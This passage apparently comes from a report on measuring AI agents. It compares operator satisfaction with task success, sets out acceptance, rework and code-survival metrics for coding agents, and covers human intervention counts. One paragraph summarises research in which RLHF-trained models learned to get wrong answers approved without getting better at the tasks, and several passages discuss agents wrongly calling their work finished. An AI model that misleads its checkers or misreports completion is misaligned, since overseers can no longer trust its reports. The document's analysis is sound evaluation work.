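The participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the benchmark to be successful. They judged 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they called at most 67% of those runs successful. A failed run was therefore at least as likely as a passed one to be judged successful. The participants were better at recognising legitimate refusals. The survey had a separate answer for when company policy ruled out the request and the agent had explained this, and 81% of the runs given that answer had passed.

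This is stronger evidence than the transcript ratings in one respect, because the participants judged conversations they had taken part in. But they were still acting, and no flight or refund of their own depended on the result. The benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and scoring, so some of the "failures" that people called successes may have been successes. Until those errors are corrected, 70.6% shouldn't be treated as the rate at which people miss a failure.

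When GPT-5.1 rated conversations on the same survey, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.1 points higher than the participants did and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.8 points higher, but task completion 0.15 points lower. If the simulated users in PersonaCUABench have the same biases, real people would give completed tasks fewer top ratings and would judge more of the failed tasks to be complete. That is a guess, because PersonaCUABench used a newer model and a different kind of task.

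Simulated customers also made the agent's job easier. People wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. People were also less polite and more likely to hold back details until asked. The agent passed 63.6% of its tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The differences also appear outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users as both planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. The two groups differed in how they gave feedback and how well they noticed invented information, though their conversations were similarly useful. Simulated satisfaction can help a developer find cases to examine, but it can't establish whether real operators would be satisfied.

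### Believed and measured benefit

In each of these studies, the person or model giving the rating had no real stake in the work. A 2025 METR trial asked people about work they cared about. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks done with AI actually took 19% longer.

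The developers had read, corrected and used the output, but on average they were still wrong about whether the tools had saved time. Speed is hard to judge from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without the tools. A developer who can tell whether a piece of code works may still have no good way to tell whether it took less time than writing it herself.

The slowdown has probably ended. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new data unreliable because some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The newer result makes a time saving more likely, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at estimating it.

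People can also misjudge quality because training has made the work more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading questions and programming problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve. They then had people check the answers within a few minutes. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

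Those models are old and the checkers had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. The mechanism is still relevant whenever a developer tunes an agent or its evaluator towards quick approval. Approval can rise because the work is better or because its faults are harder to see, and the developer can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

### When taste decides and when facts decide

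On one view, the operator's satisfaction is the goal, and a test or rubric is only an attempt to predict it. This is convincing for a logo, a room design or the tone of a letter. If the operator dislikes the logo, no checklist can show that she is mistaken. The view also explains why a checker shouldn't overrule an operator who asked only for a draft, or for any gym nearby. The agent works for her, and the recorded requirements may be out of date or may never have been hers.

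The other position is that her satisfaction is only evidence that she got what she needed. This view fits tasks such as a refund, a dosage or a calculation. Bodhwani and colleagues cite a maths tutoring session about eleven players who each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that each player makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. A person rated the session 10 out of 10. The maths was wrong in 12 of the 31 tutoring conversations that people rated 8 or higher. The answer is wrong however satisfied the student is, and a student who came to learn would presumably lower the rating on finding out.

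That last point is a problem for the first position. An operator who approves work because the agent misreported it hasn't approved the work she received, so her satisfaction can serve as the goal only if she knows the relevant facts. The second position also has a problem, because somebody has to decide which facts count as success, and a recorded end state is a sound standard only if it is the one the operator wanted. In one PersonaCUABench task, the user wanted a link to a holiday rental sent to a group chat. The agent didn't send it and said so, but the checker passed the run because it looked only at the search settings.

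Many people seem to treat the two kinds of work differently already. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) asked 153 chatbot users, most of them students, which kinds of output they always check. They named factual content most often (68%), then numbers (52%), while 37% named creative ideas. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and they don't show how well anyone checks.

Most deliverables contain both kinds of requirement. In the brief on fast charging, the reader decides whether she wants a recommendation, but the figure for the company's loss must match its accounts. One way to sort them is to ask whether the operator would withdraw her approval if she learned a particular fact. If so, that fact needs its own check, however pleased she is. If nothing she could learn about the work would change her mind, her preference is a sufficient standard.

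### Testing a verdict against an operator's ratings

Developers often validate an evaluator by showing that it agrees with human ratings, but in the customer-service study, the panel's satisfaction ratings did not indicate whether the customer's task had succeeded. Two language-model judges had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with those ratings, about as high as the raters' agreement with one another, so by this test they were excellent stand-ins for a person.

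The choice of standard can greatly change the number of false approvals. An evaluator that approved exactly the 40 conversations that satisfied the panel would have made no false approvals by the panel's ratings, but 23 by the task check.

The operator should therefore see the outcome before her judgement counts as the standard. For a booking, she should see the booking itself, not only the agent's message about it. She should also see her original request, including any instruction to stop for approval, so that she doesn't mark the agent down for obeying her. Where a test or record can settle whether a factual requirement was met, its result should be recorded separately alongside her judgement, because if the two were averaged, a high rating for courtesy could hide a failed payment.

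Even a careful operator will miss some faults. She may use a program for months before anyone finds its security flaw, and until then her considered judgement will agree with the agent's mistaken approval. When faults are this hard to notice, a low false approval share may mean only that the agent and the operator have missed the same ones.

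## How are acceptance and rework measured?

Operators also show their judgment of work by approving, editing, publishing or later removing it, and these actions leave a record even if nobody asks for a rating. The acceptance rate is the share of deliverables that the operator takes into use within a stated time, with a stated rule for what counts as use. Rework means correcting a deliverable's shortcomings after the agent has called it finished. The table lists seven measures of acceptance or rework, where *N* is a number of days fixed in advance.

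| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | Deliverables approved ÷ deliverables submitted for approval | A log of approvals and who gave them |
| Merge or publication | Deliverables taken into use ÷ deliverables with a final decision | The status of every deliverable, including undecided ones |
| Share of output kept | Agent's lines in the version used ÷ all lines the agent wrote | A log of the agent's edits, and the version used |
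| Edits before use | Delivered lines the operator changed or removed ÷ lines delivered | The version delivered and the version used |
| Later corrections | Deliverables corrected within *N* days ÷ deliverables in use for at least *N* days | Later changes, with the reason for each |
| Reverts | Deliverables undone within *N* days ÷ deliverables taken into use at least *N* days ago | A link from each reversal to the work it undoes |
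| Review and repair time | Minutes spent checking and fixing ÷ deliverables accepted | Working time, including time spent on rejected work |

These figures are easiest to collect for software, because version control keeps every saved version of the code. For a drafted letter, the operator would have to keep the agent's draft and count the words she changed before sending it. For customer support, she could count the cases that customers reopened within *N* days of the agent closing them.

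### Approval without comment

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. AI use may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers estimated that it multiplied the number by only about 1.5 when they compared developers with colleagues in the same month.

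The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around 50%. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment therefore rose from about 56% to 70%.

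An approval rate would have hidden this change. An approval without comments may come from a careful reviewer or from someone who barely read the code, and both appear the same in the log. Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically, so checking an agent's verdicts against those approvals would only compare one program's output with another's.

Reviews have become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests, and to 46% for the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found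 that in open-source projects, most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

### Merge rates on public repositories

Most acceptance rates for coding agents come from a collection that *AIDev* (2026) describes. It contains pull requests by five agents on the code-hosting site GitHub: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests from the more popular projects were merged. The rate was 82.6% for Codex, 65.2% for Cursor, 59.0% for Claude Code, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. The overall figure mostly reflects Codex, which supplied almost two-thirds of the pull requests. The other four agents together had a merge rate of 51%.

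These rates depend heavily on which pull requests count. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) starts with the same 33,596 pull requests but keeps only those that were closed, belonged to projects with permissive licences, and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Copilot's rate then rises from 43.0% to 68.0%. The filter removed about 2,780 of Copilot's pull requests, and projects had merged only about 23% of those.

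Both figures can be useful. The lower one estimates how much of Copilot's work had been merged when the data was collected, and the higher one estimates how often a project accepted the work after someone had responded to it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) follows a common rule that leaves out open pull requests and counts closed ones as accepted if merged and rejected if not. This rule overstates an agent's acceptance rate if maintainers tend to ignore its poor pull requests instead of closing them.

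Merge rates also vary by type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports 84% for documentation and 55% for performance improvements. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found Codex ahead in most categories, so its lead doesn't come only from easier tasks. The lead could still come from how people use the agents. If users of one agent inspect its work before opening a pull request, their rejections are never recorded.

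The ranking of agents by acceptance rate isn't stable either. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude ranked first, although developers mainly used it in larger and more complex projects. The original AIDev pull requests date from before August 2025, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models.

A pull request can be rejected for reasons other than the quality of the work. According to the research summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejections in one hand-checked sample came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. Of these, only failed builds or tests clearly indicate a fault in the code. Merging also depends on the reviewer. METR found that maintainers refused about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

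Comparing an agent's rate with a human rate for similar work removes some of these problems. The same summary reports that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and that they merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than ones the same authors wrote themselves for the same projects. The second comparison is fairer because it holds the author's skill and reputation constant.

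On public repositories, the person who decides whether to merge code is often not the agent's operator. The operator may be satisfied with code that a maintainer rejects. When operators can merge the code themselves, the merge reflects their own decision, but possibly no one else has reviewed the code.

### How much of the agent's code do developers keep?

A merge shows only whether code was accepted, and the developer may have thrown away half of the agent's work before merging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agent's work survived. Its dataset was first released in April 2026, and the September version holds almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and links it to the resulting commit, a saved set of changes to the code.

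To find out who wrote each line, the researchers started with the files as they stood before the agent's work. They replayed the agent's edits in order and, after each one, compared the old and new versions line by line. New lines received an "agent" tag, and lines that had been there from the start kept a "base" tag. Finally, they compared the result with the commit to see which of the agent's lines the developer had kept. This gives two rates:

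coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent's lines in the commit ÷ agent's lines still present when it finished

The first was 59.4% and the second 65.4%. They differ because agents had replaced some of their own lines. The table shows what happened to all the lines agents wrote, with the figures for user rewriting calculated by subtraction.

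| What happened to the agent's lines | All sessions with agent code | User and agent both wrote committed code | Agent wrote at least 99% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| User rewrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| User deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Baumann and colleagues note that an agent typically overwrites its own work after the user has objected and asked for a new version. If the agent had already called the work finished, this is rework, even though it can look like ordinary drafting because the agent made the change. The survival rate doesn't count this rework, which makes the agent look better.

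Users deleted about eleven times as many lines as they rewrote, so a measure of edits before use would miss most of what they rejected if it counted only rewritten lines. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form, and the other eight came back the same or slightly changed. A deletion doesn't prove that the code was bad, since the user may have asked for a temporary test or for two alternatives to choose between.

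Users kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, 65.0% compared with 55.9%. The agent's work may have been better in those sessions, or users may have examined it less closely. A security scanner gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in commits that were almost entirely the agent's, compared with 0.15 in mixed commits and 0.12 in human-written ones. But the kinds of project may have differed, and users objected to the agent's responses about as often in all three groups, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

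The 59.4% share of code kept is probably too high for coding sessions in general, because the collection excludes sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's output entirely. If including those sessions added 10% more code, the share kept would fall to 54%. The researchers could also match lines to commits unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions. The share kept was 44.3% in the April release, but the later release has over three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so the rise doesn't establish that agents improved.

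### How long does the code last?

Code that reaches a project may still need replacing a week later. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 AIDev repositories, following them until the end of 2025. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether agents' code lasts longer than people's, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the disagreement came from how each study measured survival.

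A survival curve shows the share of lines that nobody has yet changed or deleted at each point after the merge. The calculation accounts for lines that researchers could observe only briefly. Suppose 100 lines are merged and 10 change in the first month, which leaves 90%. Of the remaining 90 lines, 30 were merged so recently that their second month hasn't happened yet. If 6 of the other 60, or 10%, change in their second month, the curve falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the 30 recent lines as unchanged would give 84%.

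A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups of lines change. Suppose that in a given week, 10 of every 1,000 human-written lines that have not yet changed are changed. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 of every 1,000 such agent-written lines change that week, and a ratio of 1.5 means that 15 do. The agent's code lasts longer than human code when the ratio is below 1 and changes sooner when it is above 1.

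The ratio for code by Devin, which takes on whole tasks with little supervision, moved from well below 1 to well above 1 as the researchers changed their method. A difference is statistically reliable only if its 95% confidence interval, given in the table, excludes 1.

| How the researchers measured Devin's code | Hazard ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
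| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Every line counts once, with copied-in and generated code included | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Every line counts once, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

Measuring rework per line or per pull request can give different results. One pull request contained 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's lines, and only 4.8% of them changed. It dominates a per-line average, but has no more weight than a ten-line repair when every pull request counts equally.

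Copied-in and generated code distorts the comparison of how long human and agent code lasts. Projects often store third-party libraries and machine-generated files alongside their own code and replace them whole, which changes thousands of lines at once. In this sample, 96% of the copied-in and generated lines that the researchers' earlier study identified were in human pull requests, most of them in a single file. With such code included, the share of human lines that changed rose from 25.0% to 46.5%, which made the agents' code seem to last much longer by comparison.

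The length of follow-up also changes which work gets counted. Requiring eight months of follow-up removed 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the enormous one. When Rahman and colleagues kept the same smaller group but followed it for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with the longer follow-up. The result had therefore changed because the sample was different, not because the follow-up was longer.

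Measuring over a short period can also reverse the ranking of human and agent code. After 30 days, about 90% of human-written lines were unchanged, compared with 88% to 89% of the agents' lines. By the end of 2025, however, a larger share of the human-written lines had changed. Neither difference is statistically reliable.

The confidence intervals are wide because lines in the same project tend to change together. If the researchers had treated every line as independent, the interval for the first row would have been 0.88 to 0.91, which would have looked like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. Across 44 combinations of methods, they found no reliable difference between Devin's code and human code in 40, earlier changes to Devin's code in three and later changes in one. For the other four agents combined, the code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no difference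 in 19 and changed sooner in one. Copilot accounted for most of that result.

The comparison should at least stay within the operator's own project, because the result can reverse from one repository to another. In one repository, 17% of the lines by these other agents had changed, compared with 93% of the human lines. In another, 73% of the agents' lines had changed, compared with 1% of the human lines.

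### Which later changes are corrections?

How much of an agent's code remains unchanged is a poor measure of satisfaction, because people also change good code, for example to add a feature, and bad code can survive because nobody runs it. To measure rework, the operator has to know why each change happened.

Many studies infer the reason for a commit from words in its message. Rahman and colleagues describe a commit whose message began with "fix", although it only adjusted the style of 128 lines written by Devin to satisfy an automatic check. Of those changes, 111 affected only names, values or formatting. Keyword rules still classified the commit as a bug fix.

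The researchers compared keyword rules with three language models on 618 commits that a person had labelled. The rules agreed with the person only fairly well, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored about 0.7, similar to the agreement between two people. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that about one in four later commits fixed a defect, for both agents' code and human code. An operator who counted every later change as a failure would therefore overstate rework roughly fourfold.

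People made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code. When an agent made one, it was almost always the agent that had written the code.

### Flat rates and doubled output

He and colleagues studied a company that doubled its output per developer without a clear rise in the usual signs of poor quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others by the same developer in the same month. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

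A nearly flat merge rate can still mean much more discarded work. If the 91% and 85% rates apply to the months when developers averaged 21.2 and 44.3 pull requests, unmerged pull requests rose from about two per developer each month to almost seven. Reviewers may have spent time on many of them.

The share of pull requests that reverse earlier work also fell slightly, even though the number of reversals rose. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reversals per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. When output grows this fast, much of it is too new for anyone to have found its faults. Tracking each month's deliverables for the same number of days avoids this problem.

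He and colleagues also found that AI-authored pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reversals of earlier changes. This figure describes who wrote the reversal, so it doesn't show whether developers reversed AI-written code less often. Counting reversals also misses repairs, since developers often correct a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain.

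### Time spent on review and repair

After the company set its target, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than the same author's other pull requests of similar size that month. This time includes nights, meetings and waiting, and the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled, so longer queues could explain at least part of the delay. The AI-authored pull requests also received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

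To learn whether the agent saved time, the operator needs a different calculation:

time saved = time the work would have taken without the agent − time spent instructing, reviewing and repairing

An operator can record the time she spends reviewing and repairing an agent's work, but she has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial got the overall saving badly wrong. She should also count the time spent on work she rejected. Suppose an agent delivers ten reports that take 20 minutes each to review, and the operator accepts six after 30 minutes of repair each. The accepted reports took 50 minutes each, but including the time spent reviewing the four rejected ones raises the figure to about 63 minutes per accepted report.

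### One deliverable under four measures

An agent delivers a 200-line change that adds search and export functions to a program, having overwritten 20 more of its own lines along the way. The operator deletes 40 of the delivered lines and rewrites 20, so she edits 30% of the work, and then merges it. Two weeks later she discovers that the export function damages files and removes the 35 agent-written lines behind it. The other 105 lines are still in place after 30 days. (The case is invented.)

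| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Merged within a week | Accepted |
| Share kept at merge | 140 of 200 delivered lines | 70% |
| Share kept after 30 days | 105 of 200 delivered lines | 52.5% |
| Revert | Any part undone within 30 days | Reverted |

Small changes to the rules alter the scores. If the agent's overwritten lines count, the share kept at merge is 140 of 220, or 64%. Measuring survival from the merge instead of from delivery raises the 30-day figure to 105 of 140, or 75%. Counting only complete reversals, or using a one-week window, would give a count of zero.

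None of these scores shows whether the agent was right to call the work finished. The operator might still accept the deliverable after learning about the fault if she mainly wanted the search function, but she would reject it if she had ordered it for the export. In that case, the agent's verdict would be a false approval, even though more than half of the deliverable's lines remain in use. The record can show that she removed 35 lines on day 14, but she has to explain why and say whether she would still have accepted the rest.

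## How is required human intervention measured?

The acceptance rate doesn't measure how much help an agent needed. An operator may merge code from two agents after correcting one six times and the other not at all. To distinguish the agents, she has to count interventions, which are actions a person takes, during or after the agent's run, without which the work would have stopped or gone wrong.

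### Required and optional help

Logs record many human actions that don't meet this definition. The table lists five kinds of action, with who usually starts each one and whether the work needed it.

| Action | Usually started by | Required if | Optional if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a step | Agent | The person blocks or changes a harmful step | She clicks "yes" to a harmless one |
| Answering a question | Agent | The agent lacks a password or a fact only she knows | The agent could have found the answer itself |
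| Correcting the agent | Person | The agent was heading for a wrong result | It would have caught the mistake, or she changed her mind |
| Taking over | Person | The agent was stuck or about to do damage | She preferred to do that step herself |
| Repairing the deliverable | Person | She couldn't use it as delivered | She added something she hadn't asked for |

A routine approval holds up the work until the operator clicks, but changing the settings would remove the need for it, so it belongs in a separate count. Repairs after delivery are rework, and including them as interventions too would count them twice.

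The last two columns depend on what would have happened without the person, which a log can't show. In software, the operator can sometimes find out by saving a copy of the files when she interrupts and letting the agent continue on the copy.

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied 20 people who each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause or override. People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, kept repeating the same steps, or couldn't get past a page, for example because of a captcha. They also stepped in when the agent's choice, such as a brand of toothpaste, went against a preference they had never stated and noticed only then. Some stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong because an earlier attempt had failed, and the log doesn't show whether that precaution was necessary.

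The count also depends on who answers the agent's requests. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a group of agents translated six programs from C to Rust and asked for help 125 times. Another agent, acting for the user, answered 96 of these requests, and a person received the other 29. Ten of the 29 concerned what the task required, seven concerned how the agents should work, and three were design decisions that the system couldn't make. The right count for the person's workload is 29, but 125 better describes how often the working agents couldn't proceed alone. The 96 automatic answers are sound only if the user would have given the same ones.

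### Per step, per turn or per minute

Huq and colleagues define three rates for a user:

intervention frequency = times the person took control ÷ all steps

intervention intensity = person's steps ÷ agent's steps

handback rate = takeovers after which the agent resumed ÷ all takeovers

Suppose an agent takes eight steps, the person takes one, the agent takes seven more, and the person does the last four. She has taken control twice in 20 steps, a frequency of 10%. The intensity is her 5 steps divided by the agent's 15, or 33%. She returned control after one of the two takeovers, so the handback rate is 50%. The handback rate matters because when the person finishes the job herself, she has no finished work by the agent alone to judge.

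On the ten tasks that everyone did, people took an average of 1.6 of 8.7 steps and 24 of 117 seconds. If they watched the agent in between, the task occupied them for nearly the full 117 seconds. (The step averages are uncertain, because the paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what they imply.)

Huq and colleagues sorted the 20 users into four groups by how they supervised. One group rarely stepped in, one stepped in often, one stepped in late and kept control, and one stepped in early and handed control back. The intervention rate therefore depends on the person as well as the agent, so comparing two agents requires using the same people for both or randomly assigning people to agents.

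The count also depends on how events are grouped. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) treats all the comments a person leaves before the agent's next session as one intervention. Ten comments left at once therefore count as one, but the same comments count as ten if the agent runs a session after each.

Per-turn rates look much smaller than per-session rates. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. If a user has an independent 5% chance of interrupting each turn, she interrupts about 19% of sessions with four turns and 87% of sessions with 40. Rates per action are even lower and vary with the user. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, an expert's message set off about 12 actions and a novice's about five. If both corrected the agent in every fifth message, the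 expert's rate of corrections per action would be less than half the novice's.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by measuring supervision in minutes. In the translation project, each intervention took roughly five minutes, so the 29 interventions took nearly two and a half hours, or about 24 minutes per program. A fair total would also include the time she spent watching and refocusing after each request.

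### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The two figures may describe different work, because the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories of task and the intervention figure is an average per session. Claude did the work, sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether they had succeeded. The intervention count probably includes more than interruptions. Even if staff interrupted 9% of turns, a session would have to last about 37 turns to reach 3.3 interruptions, and Anthropic's later study puts a typical session at about four turns.

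More experienced customers approved individual actions less often but interrupted the agent more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the drop in approvals may only reflect people finding the setting that turns these requests off. Users who were unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

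Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for half a million interruptions, and the reasons the agent stopped on its own in half a million completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
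| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Requests for access clearly required human intervention, and most corrections probably did too. In 14% of interruptions, people had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, which is weak evidence of whether the agent was failing. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions to check Claude's labels. The results also come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, where people can test the output more easily than in law or medicine.

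On complex tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in sessions that developers had published, where Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The results may differ because the studies covered different users and classified stops differently.

Baumann and colleagues also counted objections made after the agent had finished its turn. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. Counting only interruptions would have missed about nine-tenths of the times users pushed back. The 46% is also fairly direct evidence about the agent's judgment of its own work, since the agent had stopped working and the user was dissatisfied with the result. It doesn't measure how often agents wrongly approve their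 own work, because agents often end a turn without claiming to have finished the job.

A language model nevertheless rated 87.5% of these sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Sessions can end well because people keep objecting until the work is right, so the success rate of sessions doesn't measure how often agents would succeed on their own.

### Successful tasks that had help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports human intervention separately from success on long tasks. The company used an automated classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that its research staff gave to agents, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

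The figure puts an upper limit on how often the agents succeeded alone. If, hypothetically, they had succeeded on 70% of these tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without intervention. The figure doesn't show how much help the tasks needed, because a one-line answer counts the same as an afternoon of repairs. It also doesn't show that every intervention was necessary.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may be the ones where a person's judgement matters most. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so its staff could not have watched everything the agents did and may have missed some tasks that needed intervention.

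### When a missed fault looks like success

Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions describes a way to measure success without asking the user. A model reads each transcript and judges whether the user succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. A session counts as a "verified success" if the model judges it successful and finds at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

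By this standard, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. At least partial success was far more common, at 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others. The strict measure depends partly on whether users say they got what they wanted. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, and Anthropic suggests that they may simply be more likely to say so.

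Anthropic took its success rate from transcripts and could not observe whether anyone later used or discarded the code. If a user overlooks a fault, she doesn't interrupt or complain, so the transcript contains less evidence of failure. Reduced attention could therefore lower the intervention count and raise the measured success rate. There is no evidence that this happened among Anthropic's staff, but it can't be ruled out from the transcripts.

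### Self-driving cars in California

Regulators of self-driving cars relied on a similar count for years. California required companies testing on public roads to report the miles they drove and their disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver took control. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counted a disengagement when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to take over immediately, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, which covers the reports for 2019.

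The driver had to decide what safety required, usually without knowing what the car would have done next. A critic quoted by Claims Journal (2020) wanted policymakers to specify when a driver should take control and to require fuller descriptions of the car's behaviour. Without such rules, a company with cautious drivers reports more disengagements than one with bold drivers, even if their cars are identical.

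Companies also tested on different roads. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, a law firm's commentary, argues that companies' varied testing strategies made the disengagement figures misleading and that the measure rewarded testing in easier conditions. A company could drive more miles between disengagements by choosing quieter streets, and an agent developer could similarly reduce human interventions by choosing smaller tasks.

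California has now dropped disengagement reporting, which the state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the definition VentureBeat quoted. Given such different descriptions, companies probably did not all count the same events.

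The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement in April. Companies now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. A test driver's takeover falls under the system-failure rule only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the car from driving reliably. This excludes routine takeovers, but also precautionary ones that may have prevented a crash. A car can record hard braking whether or not the driver was paying attention. The equivalent for an agent would be a failed payment or a restored backup, which an operator can count even if nobody supervised the run.

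### Why would the count fall?

Interventions may become rarer because the agent works better, people give it easier tasks, or they pay less attention. People also stop intervening when they give up. In Anthropic's later study, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the shares spent operating software, analyzing data and writing grew. If these kinds of work need different amounts of help, the average number of interventions would have changed even with the same agent and equally attentive users.

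People may also pay the least attention to the hardest tasks. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

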